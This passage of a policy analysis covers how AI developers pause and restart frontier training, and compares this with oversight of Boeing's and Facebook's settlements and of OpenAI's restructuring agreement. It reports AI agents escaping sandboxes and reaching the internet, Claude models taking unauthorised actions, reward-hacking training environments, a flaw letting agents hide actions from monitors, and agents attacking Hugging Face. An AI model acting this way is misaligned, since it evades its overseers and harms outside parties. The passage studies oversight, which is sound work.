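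The new monitoring also included a small restoration clause. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The trigger and the time limit are clear, but employees still have to stop the work themselves, possibly against the wishes of colleagues.

OpenAI also set the conditions for the largest run. It wanted to validate its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say what results would be sufficient or name any outsider who had to agree. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its danger thresholds. OpenAI had good reason to do this, because most of the document dated from 2023 and models were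 now reaching its upper thresholds, but it meant the company was revising its standards while deciding whether it had met them.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, thought the pause was a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that nothing guaranteed that companies would do this. It also reported that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Such staff are among the few people who can object when a company judges its own tests.

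The second pause began in September, after an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

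This time the company cut frontier training off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. They also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many other organisations use. OpenAI said it had fixed the previously unknown flaws in its own defences, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions.

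Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered initial guidelines and called full safety cases, detailed arguments that a system is safe enough, "an aspirational north star". OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so the public could not comment on the evidence until training had been running for three weeks.

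Outside evaluators had examined some of OpenAI's systems, but they did not approve the restart. On 22 October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI could therefore resume before outsiders had checked its repairs, though this does not show that the new offline systems were unsafe.

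### Anthropic's pause and delay

Anthropic had already tried a version of staged lifting in the spring. After finding that some of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, rewarded cheating, it froze changes to them for about a month in April. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job.

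The summer pause followed several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that detects and blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some risky environments remained off until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better classifier was ready. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had previously argued it would have no immediate need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

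Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Staff under pressure to restart a project might make the same mistake with any internal test. The company said it was tightening the rules for dismissing warnings and that METR would independently review the summer's incidents.

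Anthropic's next restriction was a delay to pre-training of at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay will continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

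Amodei presented the delay as a significant concession, but nobody gave Anthropic anything in return. The delay was a sacrifice in one sense, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can reflect many other things.

| Pause | Who set the restart conditions? | Did the company publish them beforehand? | Could an outsider refuse? |
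|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Partly, on 18 August, while its largest run was still on hold | It named nobody with that power |
| OpenAI, September to October 2026 | OpenAI | Only general guidelines, three days before the restart | It named nobody with that power |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Anthropic | No, it described its safeguards after most training had resumed | It named nobody with that power |
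| Anthropic, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | It announced general aims but no pass mark | It named nobody with that power |

### Telling repair from retreat

A developer may lift a restriction because it has dealt with the danger, or because it is no longer willing to keep the restriction even though the danger remains. These cases can look the same from outside, because in both the developer announces improvements and resumes work. An overseer can distinguish them by asking what fault prompted the restriction, what the developer changed, and whether anyone tried to make the fault happen again.

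By this standard, OpenAI's October restart looks more like fixing a problem than backing down. A model had reached the internet, so the company removed internet access and then attacked its own defences. Anthropic's decision to leave some training environments switched off also suggests it was addressing specific dangers. But when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it changed the rule instead of meeting it. There were serious arguments for the change, but it did not by itself make any model safer.

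Fixing the immediate fault may leave a much larger danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomed Amodei's November essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. He wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate that agreement. On this view, six weeks of better security could fix the immediate fault but fall far short of making the risk very small. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

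Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had a more practical complaint about the summer pauses. In an interview for *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". A company that chooses its own restart date can be careful, but its rivals and the public cannot predict when it will stop or check why it started again.

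Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei also wants legislation to require them. The evaluators could watch the repairs and report a premature restart. They could prevent one only if the company agreed in writing not to resume without their signature, or if a law required their approval.

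## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

An evaluator inside a company may notice a broken promise, but someone else has to decide how to respond. The US government had to decide this for Facebook and Boeing after it concluded that each had broken an earlier settlement. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted stricter terms. Boeing also paid additional money, but prosecutors dropped the pending criminal charge against it.

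### From report to sanction

After signing, the developer reports on its progress and somebody inspects it. An overseer that finds a breach usually gives the developer a chance to fix it before imposing a sanction.

| Step | Who decides | Who pays | What can stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The developer writes the report to a schedule in the agreement | The developer | Vague requirements, or a claim that documents are legally privileged |
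| Inspection | The overseer's staff or an outside monitor | The public pays the overseer's staff, and the developer usually pays a monitor | Disputes over who the monitor is and what they can see |
| Finding of breach | Prosecutors under a deferred prosecution agreement, a judge under a consent decree | Each side pays its own lawyers | Loosely worded duties, or an overseer reluctant to admit that its agreement failed |
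| Repair | The developer proposes a remedy, and the overseer accepts or refuses it | The developer | Repeated extensions |
| Sanction | The overseer, often with a court's approval | The developer pays the penalty, and both sides pay for any litigation | Appeals, new negotiations or a change of government |

Boeing's current agreement contains all five steps. Under the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing and an outside consultant meet prosecutors at least every three months. The consultant's first full report is due within a year, which could be halfway through the two-year term. If prosecutors find a breach, they must send written notice before prosecuting, and Boeing has 30 days to explain what happened and what it has done to fix it. Prosecutors can also extend the agreement by up to a year. At the end of the term, senior executives must certify that Boeing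 met its obligations, and they could face charges if they lie.

### Boeing's 2021 agreement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down, and the agency had set pilot training requirements without knowing how the software worked.

On 7 January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million. If Boeing maintained an effective programme to prevent fraud for three years, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge six months after that period ended. The fine equalled what Boeing had saved on simulator training, so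 on its own it would deter only a company that was certain to be caught.

Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor. According to PubKGroup, they thought specific individuals were to blame and misconduct was not pervasive. Boeing therefore reported on its own progress, and later told the court that a monitor would duplicate the department's oversight.

The panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737-9 two days before the three-year term of Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement ended. Prosecutors still had six months to look for a breach, and they declared one on 14 May 2024. They credited Boeing with considerable improvements but found that it had not extended its anti-fraud programme far enough into manufacturing. In several assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing had identified out-of-sequence work as a risk that could lead it to deliver unsafe aircraft. The compliance department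 had taken no part in those assessments, and senior executives had prioritised keeping aircraft moving through the factory.

A monitor with access to those assessments might have warned of the problem years earlier. But a monitor assigned to check what Boeing told regulators might never have looked at the order in which mechanics installed parts. The breach consisted largely of treating manufacturing quality and fraud as separate subjects, and a monitor's instructions could have had the same flaw.

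### Why Boeing did not stand trial

In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, warned companies that such agreements "are not a free pass", as NYU's *Keeping Deferred Corporate Charges Deferred* recounts. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years of probation and accept an independent monitor.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. According to OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024), he objected that the deal gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor, and that it required the selection to follow the department's diversity policy. Boeing could also have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. After months of further talks, the judge set a trial for June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May and asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

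| | 2021 agreement | Rejected 2024 plea | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Filed but deferred | Guilty plea | Dismissed, though prosecutors can refile after a breach |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor for three years | Consultant whom Boeing proposes and prosecutors approve |
| Court supervision | No power to revise the terms | Three years of probation | None |
| Spending on safety and compliance | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |

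The 2025 agreement required another $243.6 million in fines and $444.5 million for the families. Adding the $455 million for safety brings the cost of the breach to about $1.14 billion, although Boeing might have spent some of the safety money anyway.

The Department of Justice explained why it was settling with Boeing in its *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025). It said that a settlement guaranteed immediate benefits and avoided the risk of losing at trial, that Boeing's programme had improved, and that FAA inspectors were now working full-time in the company's main factories. The families of more than 110 victims supported the agreement, supported a settlement in general or did not oppose one. Other families wanted a trial regardless of the risk.

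Judge O'Connor found some of these reasons weak. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) calls the claim about trial risk "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. The government pointed out that a jury had acquitted a Boeing technical pilot over his role in testing the plane. O'Connor replied that the pilot had presented himself as a scapegoat for Boeing's culture, which was consistent with the case against the company. He also agreed with the objecting families that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

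He dismissed the charge anyway, on 6 November 2025. The law requires a judge to presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith, and he could not refuse simply because he disagreed with them. A refusal might have achieved little, since the agreement barred the prosecutors from pursuing the case even if he denied their request. He also turned down some families' request for a special prosecutor.

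The families could not force a trial either. When they challenged the 2021 agreement, the Fifth Circuit appeals court told them in 2023 that it was too early to intervene. On 31 March 2026, the same court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had ended that agreement and left nothing to challenge. It also said it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer called this a bait-and-switch in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The court refused a rehearing on 22 May, and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September, payments to the families were about to begin.

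The finding of breach gave prosecutors the right to try Boeing, but nobody could make them do so. Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* attributes the weaker settlement to the delay until a new administration took office. The delay probably contributed, but officials had already mentioned a non-prosecution agreement as an option in May 2024, under President Biden. The judge's rejection of the plea also backfired. He had objected to Boeing's veto over the monitor, but the company ended up with no monitor and a consultant it chose itself.

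### Facebook's privacy orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, claimed that Facebook, now called Meta, had misled users about their privacy. Facebook settled in 2012 and accepted a 20-year order requiring an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. It also waived its right to challenge the order's validity in court (D.C. Circuit, 2024).

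Facebook paid the accounting firm PwC to carry out the assessments. PwC found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of users through a personality quiz. In March 2018, newspapers revealed how serious this was, and the FTC then opened an investigation.

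In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally. The FTC gained the right to approve and remove the outside assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on what managers said. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak. The new terms took effect in April 2020, after a judge approved them.

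In May 2023 the FTC accused the company of breaking the 2020 order and moved to tighten it again. The proposed terms would ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and stop it launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme met the order. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted 3–0 to begin the process. But MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data* reported that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, doubted that the alleged violations were connected closely enough to the proposed ban on using minors' data.

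In its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the FTC relied on a law that lets it change its orders when circumstances or the public interest require it. Meta argued that the agency had no authority to reopen the settlement. The FTC rejected this argument in January 2025 in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*.

Meta had more success in court. In May 2025 an appeals court revived its challenge because of a provision in the 2020 court order (MLex, *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived*, 2025). A separate constitutional case has been on hold since June 2025. In April 2026 the government was still asking a judge to reject Meta's latest attempt to stop the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). The ban could also stop Meta from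 training AI on minors' data (Yuan and Swift, *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

The main difference between 2019 and 2023 is that Facebook consented the first time. It faced a lawsuit for violating the 2012 order and had told investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion. Settling ended claims about earlier violations of that order. In 2023 the FTC offered nothing comparable in return for terms that would restrict Meta's business. Meta can keep operating under the 2020 terms while it fights the new ones, so it loses little by delaying except legal fees.

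Boeing also accepted tougher terms when it faced a criminal trial, but those terms never took effect. A change of government does not fully explain the different results, because the FTC has continued its case against Meta under President Trump. An overseer can avoid some of the FTC's difficulties if the original agreement states who can tighten the terms after a breach, and on what grounds.

### What monitors add

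A monitor is often a lawyer or former official who works with a team inside the company for two or three years. In American criminal settlements, the company typically nominates candidates, prosecutors select one, and the company pays. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett found that only about a quarter of 255 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2012 required a monitor.

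There is little good evidence on whether monitors prevent repeat offences. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of how well its corporate agreements worked. In 2021 the department estimated that 10% to 20% of its significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. That figure does not separate companies with monitors from those without. A comparison of the two groups would still be hard to interpret, because prosecutors tend to appoint monitors at the companies most likely to offend again. Researchers rarely see the monitors' reports. In 2017, for example, an appeals court refused to release a monitor's report on the bank HSBC.

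The evidence on how to choose and pay inspectors is better. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. An inspection of a company's training runs is also harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke.

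The Justice Department tightened its policy on monitors on 12 May 2025, the same day that its talks with Boeing produced an outline agreement. Prosecutors must cap a monitor's hourly rate and approve a budget. They must also consider the state of a company's compliance programme and whether another agency already oversees the company. Both considerations helped Boeing, even though the inspector general had earlier criticised the FAA's oversight.

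Cost is the most common objection to monitors. In 2007 Zimmer, a maker of artificial hips and knees, expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million for monitoring by a firm run by John Ashcroft, a former US attorney general. The prosecutor who picked the firm had served under Ashcroft. The Justice Department introduced rules for selecting monitors the following year. A budget can control fees, but an overseer should compare them with the harm a breach would cause, not just with the company's other legal bills.

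A monitor can also go beyond the assigned task. After a judge found that Apple had conspired to fix the price of e-books, she appointed Michael Bromwich to review its antitrust compliance. He charged $138,432 for his first two weeks, and Apple complained that he wanted to question executives who had nothing to do with e-books. An appeals court let him continue on the understanding that he would keep to Apple's compliance policies and training.

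Boeing's agreement prevents drift by barring the consultant from reviewing the substance of its engineering and manufacturing decisions, leaving those to the FAA, which has more expertise. But the consultant may struggle to judge whether Boeing has fixed the problems that led to the 2024 breach. An AI overseer could instead define the monitor's task by a danger, such as agents escaping from a test environment, and let the monitor investigate wherever that danger might arise.

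The third objection is capture, since a monitor who hopes for more work from the company, or from others like it, has reason to be lenient. Boeing's agreement bars the company from employing its consultant for two years afterwards, but Boeing nominates the consultant and can reject any recommendation if it explains why to prosecutors. An overseer could reduce the risk by choosing the monitor itself, paying the fees from money the developer deposits in advance, and having a second team recheck a sample of the work. It could also appoint a committee instead of a single monitor, as in the Microsoft settlement.

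### Graded responses

Boeing's agreement gave prosecutors few options between extending it and bringing charges. An overseer whose only penalty is drastic may ignore a breach because the penalty seems out of proportion, and the developer knows this. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and move to harsher penalties if a company does not cooperate.

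Suppose a developer would save 30 units by skipping a promised test. It would lose 500 if the overseer reopened the original dispute, but it thinks the chance of that is only 4%. The expected penalty is 20, so the developer skips the test. If it faced a 70% chance of losing 50 units from a bond, the expected penalty would be 35, and it would do better to run the test.

An AI agreement might contain a scale like this:

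| Breach | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A report is late or incomplete | Written notice and 14 days to correct it | The overseer's staff |
| The developer misses that deadline | A daily payment from its bond, and monthly reports until it catches up | The monitor confirms the delay, and payment is automatic |
| It skips a required test, but there is no immediate danger | 30 days to run the test, no new customers for the model until it passes, and six more months of monitoring | The overseer, with a quick appeal to an arbitrator |
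| It still does not run the test | Withdrawal of the model and loss of the remaining bond | The overseer, or a second public body if the overseer does not act within 30 days |
| It conceals evidence or creates an immediate danger | Suspension at once, and revival of the original legal case | The overseer, with court approval where the law requires it |

The overseer has to be able to skip the lower steps, because a developer that has hidden a dangerous test result should not get 14 days to correct its paperwork. The overseer also needs to remain able to pursue the original case. Boeing admitted the facts of its offence and agreed to extend the time limit for prosecution until a year after the agreement ends. Some families argued that the time limit had already passed, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed. An AI overseer could ask for the same two terms and have the developer preserve the relevant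 models and records as possible evidence.

The scale can also reward good conduct. Prosecutors can end their agreement with Boeing early if Boeing has met its other obligations and no longer needs to report. An AI overseer could similarly reduce inspections after a year of reports if the monitor had checked enough of them to know they were accurate.

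## The OpenAI restructuring agreement after one year

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments from the company. The deal loosened nonprofit control and the cap on investors' profits, two limits OpenAI had placed on itself. The attorneys general were in a better position than the directors who took Altman back in 2023, because they got detailed terms in writing and kept their legal powers afterwards. OpenAI carried out several of the terms without public dispute, but by November 2026 California was suing it over the safety of its tests.

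### What OpenAI wanted to loosen

The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. From 2019, the nonprofit managed OpenAI's commercial subsidiary and was entitled to profits above the investors' cap. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed handing the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. In May 2025, OpenAI said it would also remove the profit caps.

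Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners against the restructuring, compares the old structure with the first proposal and the final outcome.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
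| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not mentioned | No special right to govern it |

The outcome looks better than the December 2024 proposal but worse than the old structure. Which comparison is fairer depends on what would have happened if the talks had failed. If the attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring in court, OpenAI would have kept its old structure, so they gave up a lot by agreeing to the deal. If a judge would have allowed the first plan, they preserved a role in safety for the nonprofit that the plan left out. No court decided whether the restructuring could go ahead. Not For Private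 Gain considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original plan.

The campaigners also worry about the nonprofit's right to more shares, which takes effect if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That right gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed, even though its job is to restrain the company when speed is dangerous.

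### Why OpenAI needed the attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and by law the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even if the charity was incorporated elsewhere. If either had objected, the dispute would probably have gone to court, and investors would have had to put money into a company whose structure a judge might later undo.

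Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with prompting OpenAI to drop its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. The department had an obvious interest in taking credit, but OpenAI changed its plan while both reviews were under way. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta also said that his office had "secured concessions" through extensive negotiations.

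The attorneys general lost their strongest leverage when they let the deal through. California Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. Undoing the restructuring now would affect all of those investors, so a threat to do so is much less credible than a threat to block it was in 2025.

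Bonta kept some protection, because his agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. The memorandum also preserves both sides' rights in any other dispute. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the *Musk v. Altman* trial. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so he could not cancel it alone. He would have to persuade OpenAI to renegotiate, or show that it had misinformed him.

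### What the California memorandum requires

The company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. They may consider those interests on other matters, including ones that affect safety indirectly, such as lobbying. Even on safety, a breach would be hard to prove, because a director who approved a risky model for commercial reasons could claim to believe that releasing it would benefit humanity.

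The nonprofit has a more practical power through the Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI therefore cannot shrink the committee's authority by rewriting those thresholds, the way Anthropic redefined the triggers in its safety policy.

The committee's chair must be a member of the nonprofit's board but not of the company's. The chair can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same regular information as the company's directors, along with anything else they receive about AI safety. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair when the restructuring took effect.

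However, every member of the committee except the chair can also be a director of the company. The committee's powers come largely from a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments, but the public does not. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, though it does not need consent.

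The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice period starts only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so if talks during the notice period did not resolve an objection, the attorney general would have to ask a court to intervene.

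The nonprofit's control also has limits. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but it shares the power to remove them with shareholders, who can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit can also give up the special shares that its control depends on, though doing so would presumably require the 21 days' notice.

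To allow continuing supervision, senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no expiry date and OpenAI cannot amend it alone, so it is much harder to abandon than a voluntary safety policy.

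The memorandum states no penalties and includes no bond, restoration clause or standing monitor. The promised money for experts covers only transactions that require notice. The terms are still enforceable, because a judge could order OpenAI to carry them out. But a lawsuit is a drastic response to a late report or an uninformative meeting, and the attorney general has few milder options.

### Delaware's version

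Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025. Its commitments on the nonprofit's control, on basing safety decisions only on the mission, and on the committee and its chair closely match California's. California's memorandum mainly adds a promise to keep both headquarters in the state and a right to notice of a move. These terms protect jobs and tax revenue but do little to make a model safer.

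Delaware and California have similar terms, so if one attorney general loses interest, the other can continue, as Minnesota did in Minneapolis. Delaware's terms may be harder to escape, since OpenAI could move its offices out of California more easily than it could change the state whose law governs its nonprofit.

### Promises and performance

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 commitments from the two agreements. Its authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they did not conclude that OpenAI had definitely broken any commitment. They rated OpenAI compliant on five commitments and presumed it compliant on eight more, for lack of evidence to the contrary. They rated it potentially noncompliant on three and partially compliant on one, and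 left the other three open.

| Promise | Public record |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and the mission stays the same | Kept, with no known changes |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In the company's charter, but Not For Private Gain doubts that OpenAI follows it in practice |
| The committee can halt releases | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
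| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | Kept |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Probably kept: Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 |
| The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | None by early September 2026; the first was due around late October |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The contract is secret, and no staff dedicated to overseeing the company were publicly known by September |
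| Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only executive on the board, but critics say six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event has required notice |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorney general's office regularly | Nothing public |

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 is the best sign that the committee has a practical effect. He said that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He reported no pushback from the company.

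His testimony does not specify which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee had held its powers since September 2024, so it might have requested one or both delays before the attorneys general secured their terms. A company may also accept a delay of a few days much more readily than a halt of several months. Still, the committee seems to have obtained some delays without help from a court or an attorney general, and few voluntary arrangements at AI companies have a comparable record.

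The requirement for a second nonprofit-only director was a simpler test, because the memorandum set a deadline. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but put them on both boards, so neither was a nonprofit-only director. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. His post and *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026) mention no board other than the nonprofit's, so he is probably the second nonprofit-only director.

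The word "current" in the California version could cause an argument. That version requires "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify. Delaware's press release describes a requirement for two directors who are not on the company's board, which he and Kolter would meet. It would be odd for California to object, since Christiano knows more about AI risk than most people OpenAI could have moved off the company's board.

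Christiano also seems willing to criticise OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify.

The annual report should help them do that, but the memorandum requires only that it demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply with a report full of medical research and charitable grants. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover how the committee has used its authority, what staff it has, and what the company told it about safety incidents. The campaigners finished their assessment before the deadline, so the assessment cannot show whether OpenAI met it.

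Staffing may be the committee's biggest weakness. Its members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit does not need to do itself. But if the committee depends on the company for all its technical analysis, it may not notice what the company has missed.

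### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which could not have prevented the attack because the models were still unreleased. The memorandum also gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models and a right to approve its safety-related actions. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had to approve the tests or could have stopped them.

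Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the company's hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After an internal server crashed on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of this. If its directors did not know, they did not make the decision to continue testing, so their duty to consider only the mission could not have affected it. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

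### California's lawsuit

California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the state Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued the company and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

In the suit, California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested models. It also claims that the tests are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community as a whole. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

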